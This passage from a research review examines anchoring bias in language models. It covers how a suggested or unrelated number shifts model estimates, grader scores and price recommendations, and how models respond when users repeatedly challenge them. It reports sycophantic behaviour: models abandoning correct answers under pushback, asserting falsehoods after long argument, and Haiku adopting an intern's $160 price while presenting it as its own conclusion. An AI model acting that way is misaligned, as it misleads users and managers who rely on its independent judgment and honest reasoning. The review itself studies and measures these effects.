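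A model that knows the height of Mount Everest will give the same height regardless of the anchor. This apparent resistance to anchoring doesn't show how far an anchor would move the model's estimate for a kitchen. Jhang checked for this problem in a trial run and therefore withdrew GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash from the main anchoring tests. The small index reported for GPT-6.1 Sol is thus weak evidence of how anchors affect it on questions it can't answer. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, similarly discarded estimates from people who said they had known the answer.

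Another risk with famous test questions is that a model may have read about the experiment itself. Owusu and Feldman took their questions from a collection of published studies of human anchoring, and their example, Gandhi's age at death, is standard in that literature. A model could know the answer, the usual anchors and the purpose of the experiment. Asking models beforehand whether they recognize the material can reduce this risk. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), which needed unfamiliar items for a different kind of test, discarded 697 of 1,158 candidates because at least one model claimed to recognize them. Models can be wrong about what they recognize, so it also helps to check whether their baseline answers cluster on the true value.

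Making the model choose from a list can also distort the measurement. Malberg and colleagues offered eleven percentages, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. A model that would have said 41 without the anchor and 44 with it will probably choose 40 both times, while one that would have moved from 44 to 46 may jump from 40 to 50. In Owusu and Feldman's question about Gandhi, the anchors, 64 and 79, were also the lowest and highest answers available. They warn that their results depend on the list and may not carry over to free answers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar warning about its own multiple-choice questions. Fixed answers are useful for studying a model's internal workings, since every version of the question has the same options, but a test of what users will see should let the model answer freely.

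Sometimes the scoring rewards a model for following the anchor. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines tests in which a model looks for mistakes in a text and its score depends on how many it reports. If the prompt mentions the correct number of mistakes, a model can improve its score by reporting that many, whether or not it found the real ones.

### When answers split into two groups

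Suppose a model's usual price is $65 and someone suggests $100. If 60 of 100 answers are $100 and the other 40 are $65, the mean is $86, a price the model never gave. The median is $100, which implies full adoption. If only 40 answers are $100, the median is $65, which implies no effect. The pull share calculated from medians jumps from 0 to 1 as the adoption rate passes one half.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef found such a split in Claude Haiku 4.5 when they challenged its first price with a much higher one. Most of its new answers either matched the suggested price or stayed within $2 of the original. A plot of all the answers shows this split clearly, and the adoption rate then describes the result better than any average.

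Anchors can also change the spread of answers without splitting them. In Yasseri and Reher's study, anchors close to the usual answer made players' predictions more alike, and distant anchors made them more varied. If a measure divides the shift by the standard deviation, the result therefore depends on whether the researcher uses the standard deviation of the baseline answers or of the anchored ones.

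### How many answers to collect

The number of answers needed depends on how much they vary and how small a shift the tester wants to detect. For a comparison of two means, with a standard deviation *s* and a shift *d*, the usual approximation is

answers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of size *d* if it exists. With a standard deviation of 5 and a shift of 1, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392, or about 390 answers per version. These values are realistic for prices. In 1,000 baseline answers from each model, Cohen and Hage-Youssef found standard deviations of $4.72 and $5.35.

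Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of answers needed, so detecting a shift of 0.5 takes nearly 1,600 answers per version. With 100 answers per version, a tester can reliably detect only shifts of about 2 or more. Medians vary more from sample to sample than means do, so if the answers follow a bell curve, comparing medians takes over 50 percent more data, or about 620 answers per version in this example.

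With enough answers, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. Jhang therefore decided in advance that an anchoring index below 0.10 would be too small to matter.

A large sample also can't make up for having too few questions. Ten thousand prices for one T-shirt give a precise result for that T-shirt but little information about kitchens. Weber and Röseler asked 78 people 18 questions, discarded one, and scored each person's anchoring in four ways. Most questions showed a clear effect, but people who moved a lot on some questions were hardly more likely to move a lot on others. The best of the four scores reached 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. If models are similarly inconsistent, a ranking based on a few questions could change completely with a new set. Testers can check this by splitting their questions in half at random and seeing whether both halves rank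 the models in the same order.

### Testing hoped-for figures

The half-or-double test compares the estimates for a homeowner who hopes to pay $20,000 for a kitchen and one who hopes to pay $80,000. It should also include the original $40,000 version, since a real user might send that one, and a version that doesn't mention a hoped-for price.

Removing the hope removes both a wish and a number. A version that says only "I hope it won't cost too much" helps separate their effects. If the estimate is lower in this version than in the one with no stated hope, the wish alone had an effect. Any difference between the $20,000 and $80,000 versions must come from the figure, because the wording is otherwise the same.

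The logarithmic index suits this test because the doubled figure is always four times the halved one. The index should be close to zero. If the median estimates were $58,000 and $68,000 (again invented), it would be ln(68/58) / ln(4) = 0.11.

Many replies give a range, and testers should record both ends. A model could keep the middle of its range at $64,000 and still stretch the lower end to $40,000 to include the price the homeowner hoped for. If the reply also prices a smaller renovation, testers should record that figure in a separate column, because the cheaper plan can be good advice but its price isn't an estimate for the kitchen the homeowner described.

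Tone should be scored separately from the estimate. The estimate should be the same in every version, but the tone can reasonably differ, since $64,000 is bad news for someone hoping for $20,000 and good news for someone expecting $80,000. A combined score could penalize a model for breaking bad news kindly, or let a kind reply make up for a distorted estimate.

People or another language model can rate how encouraging each reply is, ideally with the dollar amounts blanked out so that they don't influence the rating. The raters should then see the amounts and judge whether what the reply says about the homeowner's hoped-for figure is consistent with its estimate. A reply that estimates $64,000 but calls $20,000 "a realistic target" misleads the homeowner even though its estimate is correct.

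## How large the pull of unrelated and loosely related numbers is

Published anchoring indices for language models range from about 0, where the number has no effect, to about 1, where the model repeats the number. The size of the effect often depends as much on the question as on the model. An unrelated number rarely changes the response of a leading model that has learned the answer, but a model with no other relevant information may adopt whatever number it has just seen. Most requests for an estimate, such as the price of a used car or a kitchen, fall between these extremes, and researchers have measured those cases least.

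### The first tests

In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge looked for several effects from human psychology in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came out before ChatGPT. They found most of the effects, but not anchoring.

In a study first posted in December 2024, Lou and Sun did find this pull in the next generation of models, including GPT-4. According to Huang and colleagues, the hints in the study included facts and expert opinions, so it doesn't show how much of the movement was a mistake.

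Even models from the same company can differ in how much an anchor affects them. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports a test in which five models each answered a pricing question 20 times under each of two anchoring conditions. The anchoring index was 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.06 for its GPT-4.5. The other three models gave the same price every time, whatever the anchor. With only one question, we can't tell whether they resist anchors in general or favored this one price too strongly for the anchor to change it.

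### SynAnchors

The broadest results for models of that period come from Huang and colleagues, who tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions they published in 2025 and revised in 2026.

Sixty of the questions followed the standard higher-or-lower procedure, with both steps in the same conversation. One was about the number of fjords in Norway, with 2,500 as the anchor. Each model answered every question 100 times after a high anchor and 100 times after a low one, except for one expensive model, which had fewer repetitions. The other 40 questions came after an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

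The table shows eight of the models, roughly from weakest to strongest. In the first four names, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Huang and colleagues counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Index, higher-or-lower questions | Higher-or-lower questions anchored | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
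|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

People typically have an index of 0.4 to 0.6 in such experiments, according to Huang and colleagues. Most of the small models were in or near that range, and the three strongest models were below it. Across both kinds of question, the share that counted as anchored ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-235B to about 61 percent for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

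Anchoring falls more on unrelated-number questions than on higher-or-lower questions. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the index for higher-or-lower questions falls by about half, while the share of unrelated-number questions that counted as anchored falls from 27 in 40 to 2 in 40. Stronger models had apparently learned to ignore a number from a slot machine, but a number they had just compared with the answer still affected them on about a third of the questions.

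That remaining third is hard to interpret, because a number inside a question can look like a hint. Jhang, who later reviewed the 60 higher-or-lower questions for reuse, also found that 19 have no factual answer because they ask about things like personal preferences, bargaining and compensation. If someone asks what compensation would be fair and mentions a sum, moving toward that sum isn't clearly an error.

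Huang and colleagues also aimed for questions that bring out anchoring. That is sensible for studying how the effect works, but the percentages probably overstate how often anchoring happens in ordinary use.

Random variation may also account for part of the smaller effects. GPT-4o's relative error on the unrelated-number questions was 0.11, which ordinary variation between answers could produce alone.

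All 11 models are now old. The newest of them came out in the spring of 2025, and several generations have followed.

### Newer models

Jhang's fall 2026 experiment presented the same wrong numbers either as random or as coming from a reliable source. It is the best available update, partly because 30 of its 50 questions come from SynAnchors. The next table gives the average index for each version when the model had to give a single estimate. The interval is the range of averages that fits the data reasonably well.

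| Model | Random number | 95% interval for the random number | Same number from a "reliable source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 0.98 | 0.00 |
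| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.23 | −0.37 |

The estimates in the first four rows are fairly precise and show almost no pull from random numbers. The last two are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Qwen3-8B's average of 0.95 would mean nearly complete adoption of the random number, but the data also fit no effect at all. The average for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, is 0.04, but the true pull could be strong in either direction.

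The index is imprecise because Jhang's main analysis uses only one answer per version of each question and divides by a small number. The high anchor is only 2.25 times the low one, so the divisor is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. If a model confuses its units on one question and its two answers differ by a factor of 1,000, that question gets an index of 8.5, which alone moves the average of 50 questions by 0.17. Leading models make few mistakes of that size on these questions, but weaker models probably make more.

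Leading models also did well partly because they knew many of the answers. In a trial with 10 other questions, GPT-6.1 Sol knew the answer 80 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did 70 percent of the time. Six of those questions came from SynAnchors, and Huang and colleagues had picked them for their obscurity, but GPT-6.1 Sol must have known at least two thirds of the answers to those six.

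But knowledge can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-6.1 Sol had been certain of every answer, the reliable source wouldn't have moved its answers either, but it moved them by 0.43 on the same questions with the same numbers. So outside information could change the model's answers to at least some questions, even though a random number had no measurable effect. This reasoning fails if the model defers to a reference source even when it already has a better answer, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

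Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning effort ignored both kinds of number. Because the "reliable" figures were wrong, its answers were more accurate than if it had followed them. Whether ignoring them was the better policy depends on how much the model knew.

Jhang also asked the models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. The index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, but both changes are well within the noise. The index stayed close to zero for the leading models.

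### When the number is the only information

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models behave in classic psychology experiments, reports the sharpest contrast between types of question. The median anchoring index was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The model gave a learned answer when it had one and otherwise repeated the anchor.

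An index near 1 may be less worrying than it sounds, according to the study itself. Nobody can know the length of an invented river, so if the prompt asks whether it is longer than 700 kilometers, 700 is the only clue, and an answer near 700 may be the most reasonable one available. Saying that there is no way to know would be better still, but experiments usually require a number.

The researchers also tested the model with a disagreeable persona, an agreeable one and none. For invented quantities, when the prompt didn't name the psychological effect, the index was 0.90 with the disagreeable persona, 0.95 with none and 0.96 with the agreeable one. If the model had been adopting the number to please the person asking, the personas should have made a larger difference. The index rose slightly when the prompt named the effect.

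People anchor substantially even on quantities they know something about. The study found no such middle range in the model, but its two sets of questions, one about famous facts and one about invented things, may have been too extreme to reveal one. The price of a particular used car falls between these extremes, because the model has seen thousands of prices for similar cars but none for that car.

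### Automated graders

Many companies use language models to grade text, often text that another model wrote. If a draft fails, the writing model revises it and the grader scores it again. The software may leave the earlier score in the grader's prompt, where it can act as an anchor.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt gave no history, a second said that the text was a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the text. They used four randomness settings and planned 100 repetitions of each combination, or 192,000 gradings in total, of which about 185,000 produced a usable score.

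All eight models had lower average scores with the third version than with the first, and the drop was statistically significant for seven of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell the most, by 0.71 points, followed by GPT-4.1's, which fell by 0.41. Three models' scores fell by about a quarter of a point, and the remaining three by less than a tenth. All of these models are at least a year old.

The average earlier score was about 2. If a typical text would have scored 4 without any history, the anchor was 2 points away. The pull share is then about 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.2 for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the most resistant models. (This is a rough conversion, because the true baseline differs by text and model.)

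Small shifts in score can have large effects near a pass mark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate was 22 percentage points lower when it saw the earlier score, and GPT-4.1's was 14 points lower. A company that uses such a grader would send many acceptable texts back for revision, and the grader might again see a failing score when it grades the revised text.

It isn't clear that the number itself caused most of this change. If it did, an earlier score of 0.5 should have a stronger effect than one of 3.5, but when the researchers examined the models' probabilities for selected texts, the exact score made little difference. Most of the change came from including the block of history at all, most clearly in GPT-4.1. The graders may have been responding to the information that the text had failed before. Earlier scores above the pass mark would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers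 left them out because accepted texts aren't normally graded again.

The graders also could not know that the score was random. A real earlier score would be evidence about the text, at least if the revision had changed little, so some movement toward it would be sensible in an ordinary conversation. But the designers of a grading system want an independent second judgment, so the first one should not influence it at all.

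Larger models weren't consistently better at resisting the anchors. Among three Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores fell by 0.25 points, the 8-billion model's by 0.01 and the 70-billion model's by 0.03. Tasks with clearer standards weren't always less affected, either. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, but scores for factual answers fell by 0.34, slightly more than those for summaries or creative writing.

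Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested the grader on a company's classification data, for which people had supplied the correct labels. The grader had to choose a category after a wrong earlier label was included in the prompt. The wrong label made it abandon about 10 percent of its correct judgments and blocked 48 percent of the corrections of earlier errors. The blocked corrections are more worrying in practice, since the main reason to check a label twice is to find earlier mistakes.

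### Numbers in pictures and in negotiations

An anchor can also be in an image. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), researchers placed a number from 0 to 10 in each of 700 images and asked six models that accept images to score the images. The number accounted for 18 to 77 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the model. Rewording the prompt changed the effect but never removed it.

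These percentages can't be compared with an anchoring index. If the 700 images would all have received similar scores without the number, even a small pull from it could explain most of the remaining variation. The models named in the results are also small open ones, such as Qwen3-VL-4B. Still, the experiment shows that a number in a photograph can affect a score, so a price tag or lot number in a seller's picture may influence an appraisal.

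In a negotiation, the anchor is usually an opening offer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over prices and instructed the selling model to use anchoring as a tactic (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*). They found that anchoring influenced the models much as it influences people. Models that reason before answering were less susceptible, as in SynAnchors.

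An opening offer, though, is relevant to a negotiation. A seller who starts at $14,000 will probably not accept $6,000, and a buyer should take that into account when deciding what to offer. The opening offer is much weaker evidence of what the car is worth. A model that bargains for a user needs to estimate what the seller will accept separately from what the car is worth, because a high opening offer can justify a higher bid without justifying a higher valuation.

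### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from treating numbers that might be evidence the same as numbers that can't be. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in stronger models, but many of their anchors were plainly irrelevant. Lou and Sun, in Jhang's summary, used facts and expert opinions as anchors and found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models. Jhang found both patterns in the same models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored the random number but moved almost halfway to the reference figure. A stronger model may well be better at recognizing which numbers are relevant, which would make it look less biased in tests with irrelevant anchors and more biased in tests with informative ones.

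AnchorBench (2026), a benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, tests plausible anchors separately from irrelevant ones and introduces them through different parts of the prompt. Placement could explain differences between the results of the studies described here, because they put the number in very different positions, including an earlier turn of the conversation, a sentence before the question, a block of technical data and a picture.

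The models' knowledge changes the results just as much. Models resist anchors on familiar facts but not on invented quantities, so a researcher's findings depend on which kind of question they mostly ask. An average over a mixed set of questions can also mislead. DeepSeek-R1's 0.28 on SynAnchors could reflect a mild pull on most questions or a strong pull on a few. In the second case, users would get mostly fine answers and some badly wrong ones.

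Huang and colleagues also dropped the minus signs before averaging, while Jhang kept them. Judging by the width of its interval, GPT-6.1 Sol's index for individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.44. If those values follow a bell curve, dropping the signs would have turned its average of −0.03 into about 0.35, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's score. This calculation overstates the effect of dropping the signs in SynAnchors, where medians of many answers remove most of the random variation. Even so, the fall from 0.28 to roughly zero should not be taken as a measure of progress between 2025 and 2026.

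*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) compared six open models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, which avoids the randomness of sampling. It included new questions that the models were less likely to have memorized. Most of the effects were toward the anchor, but their size still varied substantially between models.

### What to expect today

The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence rather than the results of any one experiment. "Leading models" means the best commercial models of late 2026, and "small open models" means those with up to about 10 billion parameters.

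| Number and question | Index for leading models | Index for small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated number, fact the model knows | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Unrelated number, quantity the model can only estimate | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Figure from a source described as reliable | 0 to 0.5 | Unknown |
| Invented quantity with no other information | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |

The second row matters most for people who ask about cars and kitchens, but it is the least certain. Its upper limit for leading models comes from the strongest models in SynAnchors, which are old and were tested on questions chosen to bring out the effect, so the true figure may often be below 0.1. The range for small models comes only from SynAnchors, where the models had just compared the number with the answer. A number that merely appears in the request may have a smaller effect.

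Suppose the request about the used car, which has a baseline estimate of $9,500, contains an unrelated reference number of 14,000. An index of 0.1 would raise the estimate to $9,950, which few sellers would notice or mind. An index of 0.3 would raise it to $10,850, and 0.6 would raise it to $12,200, high enough to leave the car unsold.

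## How models treat suggested prices from plausible to absurd

A suggested figure differs from a slot machine's number because someone presents it as the right answer, and the model has to decide how far to trust it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the pricing experiment that Cohen and Hage-Youssef published in July 2026. They collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a single T-shirt, varying the suggested price from $10 to $1,000, the source of the suggestion, and whether the model saw it before or after giving a price of its own.

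### The T-shirt and the two models

Each model read a brief about a premium cotton T-shirt that a clothing brand is about to sell online. Each shirt costs $12 to make. The brand wants a gross margin (the share of the price left after that cost) of at least 50 to 60 percent and expects to spend $25 to $40 on advertising per new customer. The brief also lists competitors' prices: $10 to $35 for fast fashion, $40 to $95 for premium basics (the brand's own category), and $100 to $180 for luxury basics. The model had to act as a senior pricing strategist and recommend one price with a short justification.

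Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two small models well behind the best ones of late 2026. They also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. Gemini had shown little or no systematic response to the suggested prices, so results from the other two may exaggerate how easily such suggestions shift models' answers in general.

In the first version of the experiment, the request included one extra sentence, such as "My direct manager suggested $78 to be the right price." The sentence attributed the price to an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, an unnamed consulting firm, McKinsey, "a previous analysis" or another language model. Each model gave 300 answers for every combination of price and source. With no suggestion, Haiku's average price was $63.71 and GPT Mini's was $56.97.

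### When the price comes before the answer

The table shows how far each suggestion moved the average price across all seven sources. Where a row has two prices, Haiku's prompt contained the first and GPT Mini's contained the second. The pull shares are calculated from means instead of medians.

| Suggested price | Haiku: shift | Haiku: pull share | GPT Mini: shift | GPT Mini: pull share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
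| $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | too close to measure | +$3.55 | too close to measure |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | under 0.001 | +$5.55 | 0.006 |

A suggestion about 20 percent above the model's usual price moved Haiku's price almost halfway to the suggestion and GPT Mini's almost all the way. Both models gave less weight to more extreme prices. That is sensible, since suggesting $1,000 for a T-shirt is a good reason to doubt someone's judgment. If Haiku had given $1,000 the same weight as $78, it would have recommended about $484.

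A small pull share can still mean a large error, because the shift in dollars is the pull share multiplied by the distance from the model's baseline to the suggested price. When the suggested price rises from $78 to $160, its distance from Haiku's baseline grows nearly sevenfold, from about $14 to $96, but the pull share falls about eightfold, so the shift only drops from $6.41 to $5.20. For GPT Mini, going from $70 to $90 makes the distance two and a half times as long but cuts the pull share by only about two fifths, so the shift grows. Even at $1,000, a pull share of 0.006 over a distance of $943 adds $5.55, which is about a tenth of GPT Mini's usual price and a larger shift than the plausible $47 caused.

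The anchoring index therefore depends heavily on which anchors a tester picks. Haiku's index is 0.45 for the pair $52 and $78, 0.14 for $30 and $100, and 0.04 for $10 and $160. For the same pairs, GPT Mini's index is 0.69, 0.41 and 0.12. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o when asked for the launch price of a smartwatch. The index could be that low because the model resists anchoring or because the anchors were far from a plausible price.

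A model with less information about a product should rely more on other people's figures. To test this, Cohen and Hage-Youssef replaced the exact costs in the brief with ranges, or left out the target margin and advertising cost. They conclude that this changed little, and most pull shares did move by less than 0.1. But the pull of $47 on GPT Mini rose from 0.45 to about 0.65 with either change. Both versions kept the competitors' prices, which may be the most useful facts for choosing a launch price, so the models still had quite a lot of information.

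### Who suggested the price

Haiku gave more weight to sources that sounded more expert. A suggestion of $52 lowered its average price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey (pull shares of 0.23 and 0.68). "A previous analysis" had almost as much influence as McKinsey, even with no author named. A suggestion from another language model had about as little influence as one from an intern. The order is reasonable, but we can't tell whether the amounts are, because the request included nothing about each source's past accuracy.

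Who suggested the price mattered even when it was $65, Haiku's own median price. The share of answers at exactly $65 rose from 33 percent to 68 percent when the suggestion came from McKinsey and fell to 24 percent when it came from an intern.

GPT Mini was less consistent. A suggestion of $70 raised its price by $11 to $12, regardless of who made it. At $90, a suggestion from McKinsey moved the price by $21 and one from an intern by $13, but at $1,000 a colleague's suggestion moved it over three times as far as McKinsey's. The oddest result was that when an intern suggested $58, the model's own median price, its average rose to $63. Neither anchoring nor deference explains this. The model may have treated an intern's price as likely to be too low, but the experiment didn't test that.

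### "Are you sure?"

In the other version of the experiment, the model gave a price before seeing any suggestion. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't switch to exactly that price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times in slightly stronger words.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the suggested price. It leaves out $65 and $58 because a model that just answers again will often give its usual price.

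| Suggested price | Haiku: price first | Haiku: one challenge | Haiku: up to five | GPT Mini: price first | GPT Mini: one challenge | GPT Mini: up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $30 / $26 | 2.9 | 83.5 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 4.9 | 25.9 | 68.9 |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8 | 97.5 | 100 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 68.1 |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1 | 63.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
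| $160 | 0 | 12.6 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku gave up its own price after a single challenge in almost every conversation where the suggestion was within about 20 percent of its median. It accepted $160 in 12.6 percent of conversations after one challenge and in 83.4 percent after up to five. GPT Mini almost never accepted $160, even when McKinsey was the source (about 1 percent of conversations after up to five challenges). These totals count every conversation in which the model ever adopted the price, because the conversation ended at that point and the model could not change its answer again.

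By Cohen and Hage-Youssef's own averages, a challenge moved GPT Mini less than the same suggestion made in advance, although they conclude that a challenge moves both models substantially more. A suggestion of $70 raised GPT Mini's price by $11.42 when it came first but by about $3.85 after one challenge. For $90, the shift fell from $17.76 to about $1.80, and for $1,000 from $5.55 to about $0.16. GPT Mini matched some suggestions exactly more often after a challenge, but in most conversations it kept its first price. When the suggestion came first, it rarely matched the figure but nearly always moved toward it. Giving a price before seeing the suggestion therefore seems to have made GPT Mini harder to move and Haiku easier.

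The order also changed how much the source affected GPT Mini's answers. When the suggestion of $70 came first, it had much the same effect from every source. When it came after one challenge, GPT Mini adopted it in 67 percent of conversations if the source was McKinsey and in 11 percent if the source was another language model.

Haiku resisted $10 far more than $160. One explanation is that the brief gives reasons to charge $160, since luxury T-shirts sell for $100 to $180 and this one has good cotton and a two-year guarantee. The brief gives no reason to charge $10, which is less than the shirt costs to make. It may also matter that $10 is much further from Haiku's usual price as a ratio. It is less than a sixth of that price, while $160 is two and a half times as high. Haiku ended up accepting the less extreme prices of $30 and $100 almost equally often.

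### New prices with new justifications

When Haiku changed its price, it also rewrote the justification. In one conversation it had recommended $48 for a shirt, as a competitive launch price for a premium basic. The user asked whether it was sure and said that an intern had suggested $160. Haiku switched to $160 and described the shirt as a luxury basic, citing the cotton, the factory's certification and the guarantee, all of which were already in the brief. It correctly calculated a gross margin of 92.5 percent and called the new price "strategically sounder than $48." Haiku left the intern out of its justification, so a manager who saw only this reply would take $160 for the model's own conclusion.

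Cohen and Hage-Youssef call this exchange representative, but only 2.5 percent of conversations ended at $160 after one challenge that cited an intern. The exchange better illustrates what Haiku writes when it gives way than how often it does so.

*Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how models respond to counterarguments, offers a partial way to spot such replies. It found that replies that changed the answer contained about six times as many phrases like "you are right" or "upon reconsideration" as replies that kept it. Replies that kept the answer were also longer. Haiku's new justification does begin with "Reconsidering the product specifications," but a model that had found a real mistake might write the same thing.

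In the pricing experiment, Haiku's answers split between the suggested price and its original one after challenges with $100 and $160. The split wasn't quite exact after a single challenge, because the answers that didn't match $100 averaged about $74, about $10 above Haiku's usual price.

### Other models under repeated challenge

Haiku is easier to sway than most models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models for moral verdicts on 240 short stories and then had a user push back. They compared each result with an otherwise identical conversation in which the user only asked for the verdict again. A mild challenge that proposed no other verdict made Haiku change its answer 21.7 percentage points more often, the largest effect among the eleven models. Claude Opus 5 showed no shift even when the user stated the opposite opinion with some confidence.

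Models sometimes improve their answers when they change them. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a model had moved toward the truth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to polite pushback by redoing the calculation, and 85 to 94 percent of the replies with written calculations ended on the correct side. Haiku often switched without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. But models generally seem to overreact to disagreement. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* reports that opposing advice changed a model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice.

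How often a model gives in to a user depends at least as much on the kind of question as on the model. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, with reasoning switched off, in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. In each conversation, a user pushed an answer three times. By the end, the models had adopted a wrong answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7 percent of those about hard logic puzzles. When the user wanted support for a personal choice, the models gave it in 77 percent of conversations.

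As with a personal choice, no calculation produces the right launch price. The brief rules out some prices, but a model can nearly always find a respectable argument for the user's figure. Models can still resist a suggested number when there is no checkable answer. Yang and colleagues also asked models about quantities that nobody can know and pressed them to accept an exact value. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never adopted it, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 35.6 percent of conversations. The researchers attribute the resistance to training against stating falsehoods. Such training may help less with prices, because recommending $160 for a T-shirt isn't a false statement.

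Reasoning helped when the model could check the answer. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped adopting wrong answers to the puzzles, but Luna still endorsed about 90 percent of personal choices, the same as before.

Most of the models in that study gave way early or not at all, and 84 percent of final adoptions appeared after the first push. Haiku fits this pattern for a plausible price such as $78. For $160, only about 15 percent of its final adoptions appeared after the first push. Repeated pushing seems to matter most when a model initially rejects the figure.

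Stronger models also become more likely to assert a falsehood when the user argues for much longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who invents a new argument at every turn. On 100 questions that contain a false assumption, Claude Sonnet 5 asserted the falsehood in 42 percent of conversations within 5 turns and in 74 percent within 25. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 25 and 65 percent.

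These rates are far higher than the 1.3 percent for facts in Yang and colleagues' study, partly because the two studies count differently. Tang and colleagues end the conversation the first time the model clearly gives in, whereas Yang and colleagues look only at the last reply, when some models have returned to their original answer. The simulated user also tailors each argument to the model's previous reply, which a fixed script can't do. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies in Tang and colleagues' study, including its own, though a human checker agreed with 88 percent of its verdicts in a sample.

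Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models. In 50 to 89 percent of the replies they analyzed where these models gave way, the reasoning still contained the correct position.

### Wrong answers and users with a preferred conclusion

The T-shirt has no true price, so the pricing experiment can't show whether following a suggestion made the recommendation worse. McKinsey's $78 might be a better launch price than Haiku's $64. The experiment also covers only one product, and its suggestions come from third parties who call their figure the right price. A user who only hopes for $78 offers much weaker evidence, but we don't know whether the models would give it less weight. A manager's suggestion may also be partly an instruction, which an assistant has some reason to follow even if the price is poor.

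Problems with known answers avoid the first of these difficulties. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave eight models 20 probability problems that tend to mislead intuition, and ran each model with and without reasoning. Average accuracy was 59 percent. The researchers then added a wrong answer to each problem as the user's own opinion, in one of three forms:

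| What the user adds | Average relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong number alone | 11% |
| A wrong number with a faulty argument by the researchers | 7% |
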